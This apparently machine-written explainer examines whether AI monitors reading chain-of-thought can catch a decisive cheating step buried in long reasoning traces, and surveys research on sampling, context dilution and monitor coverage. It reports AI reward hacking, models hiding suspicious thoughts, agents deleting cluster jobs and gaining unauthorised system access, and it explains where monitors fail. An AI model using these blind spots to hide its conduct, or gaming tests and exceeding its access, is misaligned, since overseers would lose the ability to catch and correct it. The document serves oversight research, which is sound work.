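# Can a model hide a decisive step in long reasoning from a chain-of-thought monitor?

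## What is a chain-of-thought monitor, and what would it mean to bury a step?

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing AI systems in which one model reads another model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It applies to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, called the chain of thought or trace, before they answer or act. Most of the trace is ordinary prose in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries something else. A model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, writes more reasoning between actions, and a single task can produce thousands of words.

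Older language models also wrote out their reasoning if a user asked them to, but developers train reasoning models to do it. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from the leading AI companies and several safety organisations, explains that this difference matters to an overseer because, if the score depends only on the final result, nothing in training directly rewards the model for making the trace look good. The trace may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

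Models sometimes state plans to cheat in their traces. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model in training partly finished software projects and told it to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that each check whether one piece of code gives the right result. A second model, GPT-4o, read the first model's trace, actions and final output. The first model often wrote its plans openly, using phrases like "Let's hack". In one case it wrote that it would make the testing tool skip every test, and then did so. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a task marked as passed without doing the intended work.

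The researchers also ran an action-only monitor, which saw the agent's commands and code changes but not its reasoning. It caught far fewer of the hacks. That is not very surprising, since a planted bug is harder to find in 10,000 lines of new code than in a sentence announcing it. But the comparison includes only hacks that at least one of the two monitors caught, so it doesn't show how many both missed.

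These monitors have since become routine. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that language models are commonly used to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn describe AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers run internally. Monitors are rarely used alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from probes on the model's internal activity, through a model-based reviewer and an investigating agent, to a human response.

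### What a monitor receives and returns

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that calculates shipping costs. One of the tests checks that a 3 kg parcel to Norway costs 14.50. The agent writes 6,000 words of mostly sensible reasoning about rounding, currencies and the layout of the rate table. Within that reasoning it writes, "The rate table is still wrong, so I'll return 14.50 whenever the weight is 3 and the country is Norway." It adds that line of code and the test passes, but the function is as broken as before for every other parcel.

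Programmers call this special-casing the test. The quoted sentence is the decisive step, the part of the trace that shows the agent choosing to cheat. It is also a buried step, because it is 20 words out of 6,000 and everything around it looks innocent. The agent need not have placed it there deliberately, since a step can end up buried simply because the agent had a lot of other things to work out.

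The monitor receives some or all of this material, along with instructions about what to look for. It returns a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, often with a short explanation. The developer picks a threshold, and when a trace scores above it, the system blocks the action, asks the agent to try again, or sends the case to a person.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The catch rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Neither means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks and cheats on 100 of them. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest cases. If its catch rate at that setting is 80%, reviewers receive 179 cases, of which 80 are real. Lowering the threshold might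 raise the catch rate to 95%, but if the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, reviewers receive 1,085 cases, and fewer than one in ten is real.

For this reason, a fair comparison between monitors fixes the false-alarm rate first and then compares catch rates. This matters especially for long traces, because length could hurt a monitor either by lowering the scores of cheating traces or by raising the scores of honest ones, which contain more odd remarks that a monitor might flag. In the second case, the developer would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of flagged traces manageable, and some cheating traces would fall below it. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much trouble each one causes. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again.

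### Three ways to miss a step that is on the page

Suppose the shipping trace comes back with a score of 12 and nobody looks at it. Three quite different things may have gone wrong.

**The monitor did not read the sentence.** To save money or time, the developer may have used partial reading, giving the monitor only a sample of the trace, a shortened version or a summary. If that input left out the sentence about Norway, the sentence could not affect the score, and a more capable monitor would have done no better with the same input. The developer can fix this by giving the monitor more of the trace or by choosing better which parts to include.

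**The monitor read all 6,000 words, but the 20-word sentence barely changed its score.** An overseer can test for this by giving the same monitor the sentence with only a paragraph or so around it. If the score jumps, the surrounding text was the problem. Scoring the trace piece by piece might help, but giving the monitor more text cannot, because it already had the whole trace.

**The monitor detected the sentence but judged it acceptable.** Suppose the agent had also written that the fixed value was a temporary placeholder, and that this was normal practice while someone else repaired the rate table. The monitor's explanation might mention the special case and repeat this reason for it. Such text is a rationalisation if it justifies a choice the agent has already made instead of weighing whether to make it. Detecting the sentence again wouldn't help. The monitor needs a stricter standard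 for what counts as cheating, or a way to check the excuse against the code.

An overseer cannot tell these three cases apart by the score alone, because all of them produce a low score. The monitor's written explanation helps to distinguish a step it overlooked from one it excused, but only if the explanation reflects how the monitor reached its score. Chain-of-thought monitoring relies on the same kind of assumption about the agent.

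### Steps that are missing or in code

In all three cases, the evidence was written in plain English. Two other failures can look the same from outside, and reading the reasoning more carefully helps little with either. The agent might special-case the test without writing that it intends to. Or it might state the intention in a way no outsider can follow, using private shorthand or ordinary words with changed meanings.

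*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a study of training models to write more informative traces, sorts failures along these lines. A trace may lack the information needed to predict what the model does, or it may contain that information in a form the monitor can't read. Or the trace may be clear and complete, but the monitor still gets the answer wrong. Buried steps belong to this last category, monitor failure. The study treats missing information as the most acute problem, which is reasonable because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt can't help even a good monitor. When a step is unwritten, an overseer has to examine the agent's actions or internal activity, or train the model to write more. When a step is coded, the overseer has to translate it or train the model to keep its prose readable.

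The distinction also affects how to interpret a good test result. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) introduces an automatic rating of traces for legibility and coverage, which roughly mean that a reader can follow the reasoning and that the trace contains the reasoning that led to the answer. The shipping trace could score well on both because it is readable and leaves nothing out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far one can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By that definition, the trace's monitorability would still be poor for any overseer whose monitor skims.

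### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning that only justifies

The usual argument for expecting the decisive step to appear in the trace rests on a distinction that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew in 2025. Sometimes a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning, so the text is part of the computation. At other times the model could have answered straight away, and the text may be a justification added to an answer it had already reached. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that the best-known misleading traces all came from tasks of the second kind, and that monitoring should work when the model needs its trace.

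One reason to think so is the way models produce text. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information travels up through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. The text thus serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. This guarantees that some information is in the trace, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable because models learn from human writing and by default use words as people do.

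Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the central experiment of Emmons and colleagues on 11 models. The models answered difficult multiple-choice science questions, some of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints revealed the option directly, while complex hints required a calculation to decode. Every model's rate of following simple hints without admitting it was 3 to 38 percentage points higher than its rate of picking the same option with no hint. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that did follow the hint wrote out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao concede that the models may have been unable to use a complex hint without writing out the calculation, or may just have been less inclined to use it.

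A needed step must appear somewhere in the trace unless the model can do it without writing it out, and that ability varies by model. Most of the models had to write out multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Models can also do a growing number of steps unwritten. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues found that models reason better without a trace as their base model gets better at predicting text. According to AISI figures in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra has solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

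Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need its trace for a task without needing to write down the particular thing a monitor is looking for. They gave models hard medical diagnoses and varied single facts about the patient. Suppose a model reaches a certain diagnosis 50% of the time when a fact is present and 40% when it is absent. Then the fact influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50, or one fifth, of the diagnoses made when it was present, and the traces ought to mention its influence at least that often. The researchers then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a trace, which rules out a justification added afterwards. Among correct answers of this kind, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and one clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. The method works on groups of answers, so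 it cannot show that a particular trace left out an influence. It also assumes that a fact with a measurable effect is important enough to mention, which is disputable. Still, the results show that a model can need its trace to reach an answer and leave out a fact that influenced that answer.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable again only where the monitored behavior itself requires a long unbroken stretch of reasoning. The shipping example doesn't meet that condition. The agent needs its 6,000 words to understand the project, but returning a fixed number for one parcel takes hardly any thought, and a capable agent could do it without comment. If the sentence appears, it is probably there out of habit. A complicated sabotage plan would be different, since its steps would have to appear somewhere in the text. Even then, the steps might not be prominent, and tasks hard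 enough to require written reasoning tend to produce long traces.

### Useful but fragile

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on both of these supports, which they call the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. They admit that nobody knows how much each has contributed to monitoring's success so far. Propensity alone helps monitoring to some extent. In a further experiment by Dhoot and Hao, models under no pressure to hide anything concealed their use of a hint less than 30% of the time, even where they could have decoded it silently. But training can change this propensity. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an addition to other safety methods, and warn that a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety when the task did not require the model to think out loud.

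They see several ways to lose the benefits monitoring now offers. More reinforcement learning could pull traces away from readable English. Training the trace directly, to make it shorter or more presentable, could weaken its connection to what the model does; OpenAI found that penalising an agent for suspicious thoughts taught it to hide them. Training the answers to look good could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network writes both the answers and the trace. New designs might let models reason at length internally, without text. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly describes monitoring as one layer of defence among several and says companies should, other things being equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". By December 2026, some measurements supported the concern. Taylor and colleagues report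 that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

All of these threats concern what the model writes. A buried step is a problem even if none of them occurs, because the monitor can miss the step in text that is honest and complete. Korbak and colleagues touch on this in their open questions, noting that most monitors up to then had been less capable models with a simple prompt. They suggest monitors that reason before they score, monitors that can question the agent, and monitors trained against an agent that tries to hide its misbehaviour.

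## How likely is a monitor that reads only part of a trace to see the step?

If a monitor reads a random tenth of the shipping trace, it has about a one-in-ten chance of reading the sentence about Norway. Overseers accept odds like these mainly because reading the whole trace costs more and takes longer. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and writes 500 words before each. A monitor that reads each new passage once reads 50,000 words. If it rereads everything so far at every action, to have the context, it reads about 2.5 million. The delay matters when the monitor has to approve an action before it runs, because the agent must wait. Reading the trace afterwards avoids the wait, but it is then too late to stop the action.

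Partial reading also looks safer than it is because of a separate finding that a model's answer is often fixed long before the trace ends.

### Answers that settle early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity, and had another model read the reasoning so far to judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at more similar rates. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was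 confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and forced the model to answer at each cut. They kept only traces where the reasoning had clearly helped. Even in these, the model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump often came after 13–23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The traces continued with hedging and rechecking, which had little effect on the answer.

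To test this, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed a fifth of those before it. The comparison is a little unfair because the second test also removed the text after the jump, where the model might have corrected the errors. Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text has some influence.

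Other estimates differ. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, although this would include tokens written after a lucky early guess that the model dropped and later returned to. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that further steps stop helping later, mostly 70–85% of the way through, but its chains had only 6 to 16 steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually from there. Long traces seem to contain a lot of text that the answer doesn't need, but the opening is rarely enough to reach the answer except on easy questions.

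### Text the answer doesn't need

These experiments measure whether cutting or changing text alters the answer, but an overseer wants to know whether cutting it hides something about the agent's conduct. The shipping agent makes dozens of choices, such as which file to edit, how to round, and whether to special-case the test. It might settle the rounding at word 2,000 and write the Norway sentence at word 5,000, so there is no single point after which the rest of the trace only confirms what was already decided.

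Even where there is only one answer, text that doesn't affect it can still be evidence. A model might choose an option because of a leaked answer key and mention the key only while rechecking. Deleting that remark would leave the answer unchanged but remove the only sign of cheating. On the recall questions in Boppana and colleagues' experiment, the models settled on an answer well before their text revealed it, so a monitor that stopped reading when the model committed would have stopped too soon.

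The most extreme form of partial reading is to skip the trace and read only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words associated with the hint and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The most extreme case described here is GPT-OSS-120B, which used hint words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. Some keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", are common enough that they can appear in a long trace by chance, and Young notes that the method misses paraphrases. So 55.4% is only a rough estimate of how often a model admitted the hint's influence only in its trace, but a monitor that read only the answers would clearly have missed many of these admissions.

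### The odds of reading the step

Divide a trace into N pieces, of which k are decisive, and let the monitor read m of them at random. Write C(N, m) for the number of ways to choose m pieces from N. All these selections are equally likely, and C(N−k, m) of them avoid every decisive piece. So the chance of reading at least one decisive piece is:

1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m)

The 6,000-word shipping trace divides into 200 pieces of 30 words. If the monitor reads 20 pieces at random and the Norway sentence sits in one piece, the monitor has a 10% chance of reading it. If the agent returns to the subject in four more pieces, the chance of reading at least one of the five rises to about 41%, because the chance of missing them all is (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196), or about 59%. To have a 95% chance, the monitor would have to read 90 pieces if five mention the subject, and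 190 if only one does.

The monitor also has to recognise a decisive piece when it reads one, and a fragment about returning 14.50 may look like ordinary programming without the rest. Suppose the monitor reads each piece with probability 0.1 and recognises a decisive piece it has read with probability 0.8. It then has a 0.08 chance of catching each decisive piece, and its chance of catching at least one of five is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 41%. Reading twice as much, with recognition still at 0.8, would raise it to 58%.

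These figures depend on how the monitor samples the trace. If it picks pieces individually at random, the position of the decisive ones doesn't matter. If it reads one continuous stretch of 20 pieces and the five decisive pieces are in a row, it has only about a 13% chance of reading any of them, hardly better than if there were only one. The 34% figure also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but a monitor that accepts the excuse about a temporary placeholder in one piece will probably accept it in the other four.

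### Repeated cheating and repeated false alarms

An overseer is more likely to discover that an agent cheats if the agent does it repeatedly. If an agent cheats in 30 separate episodes and the monitor has a 10% chance of catching it each time, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The monitor is much less useful for stopping the cheating, since on average it would miss 27 of the 30 episodes.

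Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model relies partly on the view that a model that tried something harmful once would probably try again, giving the monitors more chances to detect it. To support this view, Anthropic supposes that a model has n good opportunities to do something harmful and acts on each independently with the same probability. The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when that probability is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% for large n. In the other 63% of cases, the model makes no attempt or at least two.

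The calculation supports that view less than it seems to, because the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model does nothing. Among cases with at least one attempt, 58% have exactly one. Anthropic reasonably adds that a model is unlikely to tune its behaviour so exactly. But if a single attempt could do serious damage, the overseer has to plan around the chance of catching it.

A monitor's errors can also be correlated across episodes. Suppose a monitor always recognises four out of five kinds of cheating and never recognises the fifth, for an average recognition rate of 80%. If it reads a tenth of the material, with one decisive piece per episode, and the agent sticks to one kind of cheating, the chance of a catch over 30 episodes is about 77%. With independent errors it would be 92%, and it would keep rising towards 100% with more episodes instead of levelling off at 80%.

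A monitor can avoid sampling by judging every piece of a trace separately, but false alarms then accumulate in the same way. Suppose a trace has 50 pieces and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The chance that an honest trace gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. The 9,900 honest tasks in the earlier example would then produce about 3,910 false alarms instead of 99. To get back to 1% per trace, the developer would have to reduce the rate per piece to about 0.02%, which would probably lower the catch rate.

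This calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but real ones probably cluster. A project with strange test files, for example, might set off ten flags in one honest trace. The same rate per piece could mean false alarms in anywhere from 1% of honest traces, if they all fell in the same few traces, to 50%, if no two fell in the same trace. The developer therefore has to measure the rate on whole honest traces.

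### Samples, cut-offs and summaries

Random sampling lets the overseer work out in advance how much the monitor is likely to miss. Apart from the low odds of including the decisive step, its main weakness is that it separates a sentence from the text that would explain it.

With fixed truncation, such as reading only the first or last tenth of every trace, a monitor sees the decisive step only if it falls in that region. If an agent tends to make the decisive choice in the middle, reading 30 episodes this way is no better than reading one. A fixed cut-off can beat random sampling if the overseer knows where decisive steps usually fall. The studies of early commitment don't show this, because they locate the point where a model settles on its answer rather than where it takes a decisive step, and even that point varies widely between models.

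A summary has the advantage that the summariser reads the whole trace. But a 300-word summary of the shipping trace is one-twentieth of its length, so the 20-word Norway sentence's proportional share would be one word. The summary will include that step only if the summariser realises that it matters. The summariser is then doing the monitor's job and can make the same mistakes, and a person who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing.

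Anthropic's April assessment describes flagged cases that were lost at this later stage. A second stage filters the monitors' flags, discarding 95% of those from one of the two monitors, and then uses layers of summaries to bring the most worrying cases to researchers. In two incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour. In a test with five transcripts that staff knew to be bad, the second stage passed on four.

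People outside a company may see only a summary of its model's reasoning. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's risk report, the company has summarised its models' thinking by default since Claude Opus 4, to make it harder for others to train copies of the models on it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the raw traces.

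To estimate what any of these designs misses, an overseer can read a random sample of traces in full and compare the results. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks. Such audits need to be large, because if an agent cheats on 1% of tasks, a random sample of 300 traces will contain about three cases of cheating.

### What developers say they read

A developer can save effort by reading only part of each trace or by leaving some traces out altogether. Anthropic's published figures mostly concern the second. Its April assessment gives these rates for the monitors that review most employees' use of its models after the fact:

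| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent tools | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Exchanges containing agent actions, from the most common agent tools | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
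| All traffic | Prompt and response | An additional 0.02% |

The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the response-only monitor flags. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week.

These rates apply to single exchanges, and an agent's task usually contains many. If exchanges are sampled independently at 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one in a task with 10 eligible exchanges. At 0.2%, the chance is 2% for 10 exchanges and 18% for 100. The prompt of a sampled exchange may also include the agent's earlier steps, but it can't include later ones. ai.rud.is lists the same rates from the August report and adds that roughly half of the tokens from agent tools reached the prompt-reading monitor at some point.

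Some activity was not monitored at all. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an employee's agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A larger gap was in evaluations, which the monitors mostly did not cover, according to the April assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample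 of transcripts afterwards. A letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office states that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the April figures probably understate its current coverage. It has also built a classifier for its internal evaluations, which can block an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs.

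OpenAI has had a similar gap. According to Davies and Bearman, the company said chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if the monitoring had been running. Davies and Bearman's list of figures that developers should publish includes how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor, but not whether the monitor covers all the relevant traffic. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators check coverage and detection as separate claims. Both matter because the overall catch rate is their product. If bad cases are spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that reads a quarter of the traffic and catches 90% of the bad cases it reads will catch 22.5% of all bad cases.

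## Do monitors that read the whole trace miss more as it gets longer?

A developer can give the monitor the whole trace so that no step goes unread. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model, used internally by staff, that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and later added monitoring of whole runs.

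Martin and Roger (2026) note in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors had rarely gone above 100,000. They tested three frontier models as monitors (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and all three missed more dangerous actions in longer transcripts.

### Lengthening real coding sessions

Martin and Roger built their long transcripts from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the easier of their two tests, they added an obviously dangerous command to one of the agent's actions, such as one that sent the user's data to an outside address. In the harder test, they joined harmless Claude Code sessions onto transcripts from the MonitorBench dataset in which an agent takes a more subtly dangerous action, disabling a firewall.

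Each monitor received instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review its internal traffic after the fact, and had to answer true or false. The researchers adjusted the wording for each model until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the MonitorBench transcripts, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The obvious commands also became much harder to detect, and no monitor caught all of them in the longer transcripts.

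The monitor with the largest multiple isn't necessarily the worst one to use on long transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a monitor that missed 30 times as many actions must have started with a miss rate of 3.3% or less, while one that missed twice as many could have started at 10% or at 50%. Martin and Roger measured false alarms only roughly, so they also caution against comparing the models with each other.

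The monitors were least reliable in the middle of a long transcript, especially when they had to answer without reasoning first. When long harmless sessions came before and after the MonitorBench cases, a monitor that answered immediately caught only about 5% of them, while the catch rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. An overseer who tests a monitor only on cases near the end of a transcript will therefore overestimate its catch rate.

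### Which remedies worked on subtle cases

Letting the monitor reason longer before answering usually raised the catch rate. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on the MonitorBench cases with harmless text in front, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget.

The researchers also inserted a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for dangerous actions. They had noticed that monitors could spot the obvious commands if the transcript stopped immediately afterwards. The reminders helped with those commands, but not with the subtle MonitorBench actions when there were 300,000 tokens of harmless text on each side.

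Another remedy was to run the monitor several times during the session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks helped because a dangerous action was more likely to be recent when the monitor ran. But even 20 evenly spaced checks of an 800,000-token session require the monitor to read 8.4 million tokens. False alarms also accumulate, though probably more slowly than when a monitor checks separate pieces, because each check rereads most of what the previous one read.

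Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, gave the least encouraging results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with artificial one-line attacks inserted. It became much better at finding very similar attacks but showed no statistically significant improvement on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts. They also trained it to find violations of company policy in long mock spending logs, which helped a little with the obvious commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench. They suspect the first dataset mostly taught the model to notice commands that looked out of place, and they don't expect either dataset to help much in real use.

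### Comparing two runs of the same session

Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap*, using a different task, that length affects some monitors far more than others. The monitor had to decide whether an AI service had leaked one customer's data to another. For example, a customer asks for the delivery address on their account and the service states one, but the transcript doesn't show whose address it is. Xu drew the right and wrong values at random from the same pool, so that no monitor could do better than chance from one transcript of any length.

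In the comparison condition, the overseer supplies the missing evidence by running the same request again with the other customer's data changed. If the stated address changes, the first answer must have depended on that data, so there was a leak. The monitor receives both transcripts and this rule. On short exchanges, the models averaged 90.0% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. Guessing would give 50%.

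Xu then varied the length of the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, stating the value midway through other tool calls and results. Five of seven models held steady or improved, by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points, which left them barely better than chance. The average across all seven declined smoothly, although no individual model did. The short-session scores did not distinguish the two models that would fail, so an overseer has to test each monitor at the lengths it will read.

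The monitor only had to find one value in each of two transcripts and check whether the two values matched, which required no judgment about anyone's conduct. The 64 turns are also not many for an agent. On the other hand, the seven models were fairly old, and the newest dated from Claude Sonnet 4's generation.

### Diluted attention

One explanation for these failures is that the harmless text outweighs the decisive step inside the monitor. When a Transformer produces its verdict, each of its attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another) divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens in the input. Suppose the decisive step has n tokens, the rest of the text has M, and a head gives each decisive token r times as much weight as an ordinary one. The decisive step's share is then:

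nr / (nr + M)

With 30 decisive tokens and r = 100, the share falls from 75% when there are 1,000 other tokens to about 3% when there are 100,000. The step contributes much less to the verdict in the longer trace, even though it is no harder to understand.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested for this effect in 15 safety classifiers, which are small models that label a text as safe or unsafe. The count of 15 includes two settings each for two of the classifiers. The researchers surrounded harmful passages with harmless text from Wikipedia. The average catch rate fell from 73% at 256 words to 44% at 4,096 and 23% at 32,768. It also dropped sharply when the filler was code or real conversations.

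To separate dilution from length, the researchers filled other inputs with repeated copies of the harmful passage, so the inputs grew just as long but the harmful share stayed the same. The catch rate fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Dilution therefore seems to account for most of the drop in these classifiers, though length also has some effect.

Measurements inside six of the classifiers fit this account. As the text became 128 times longer, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of only 3 to 5, so the models still favoured the passage over the filler, but not by enough to offset the added length. Hiding everything except the passage raised the catch rate from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying the attention on the passage by eight, in the 5% of heads most responsive to such passages, raised it by only 6.4 points. This is evidence that attention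 matters, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained, perhaps because the other 95% of heads still gave the passage too little attention.

A falling catch rate could also mean only that a monitor flags less of everything, in which case the developer could lower the threshold. Martin and Roger's true-or-false answers can't rule this out. The classifier results are more informative because one model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, has a middle category for controversial text, which an overseer can count as safe or unsafe. At 256 words, with controversial text counted as safe, the model caught 56.5% of harmful passages with a 3.6% false-alarm rate. At 32,768 words, with controversial text counted as unsafe, it caught only 33.5% with a 4.8% false-alarm rate. It caught far fewer harmful passages despite slightly more false alarms, so it had become worse at telling harmful text from harmless text. Honest text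 can also start to look more suspicious as it gets longer. In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the gap between a monitor's suspicion scores for bad and honest runs almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens.

Dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that 18 models became less reliable with longer inputs, even on deliberately simple tasks. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing the text that coding agents accumulate, cites a finding by Du and colleagues that longer inputs can harm a model's performance even when it retrieves all the relevant information perfectly. According to a page of online notes also called *Context Rot*, performance in that experiment fell by between 13.9% and 85%, and the decline persisted when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or masked it so that it couldn't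 take attention away from the relevant part.

Agents may fail at long tasks for yet another reason, which is the number of steps involved. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell as tasks required more steps, and adding padding did not make it fall significantly faster. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. A monitor doesn't carry out the steps, but it may have to follow how they depend on each other. If so, a session with many steps would be harder to judge even if it contained little filler.

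### Monitors that could do better with other instructions

Another possibility is that monitors can recognise the decisive step in a long transcript but their instructions don't get them to use that ability, which researchers call poor elicitation. Reminders help monitors catch obvious commands, and training on similar commands quickly improves their detection. Both results support this explanation.

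Xu found a large effect of this kind without long text. In a separate experiment, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type; for example, the service gave a blood group instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program could detect every case, but seven models averaged only 58.9%. When Xu told the models to check whether the value was the right type for the field, their average rose to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

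A monitor's accuracy also depends on what the overseer asks it to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that judged an agent's actions with monitors that judged the content of the conversation. On transcripts with a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, the action monitors had a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a harmless one, while the content monitors had a 52% chance. This is weaker evidence about elicitation than it looks, because the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instruction and differed only in that the agent refused it. Some content monitors received only the messages from users and tools, so they could not detect a refusal.

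Poor elicitation can explain why performance falls with length only if instructions lose some of their effect in longer text. *TriggerBench* (2026) provides evidence that they do. It gave a Qwen3 reasoning model an instruction to follow when a certain situation came up, had it solve a competition mathematics problem, and then presented the situation. The model followed the instruction about 76% of the time after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 40% of the time after 50,000. The text in between was real reasoning, so it resembles a chain of thought more closely than the text in the other experiments does. However, the model reasoned longest on the hardest problems, so difficulty may have caused part of the decline.

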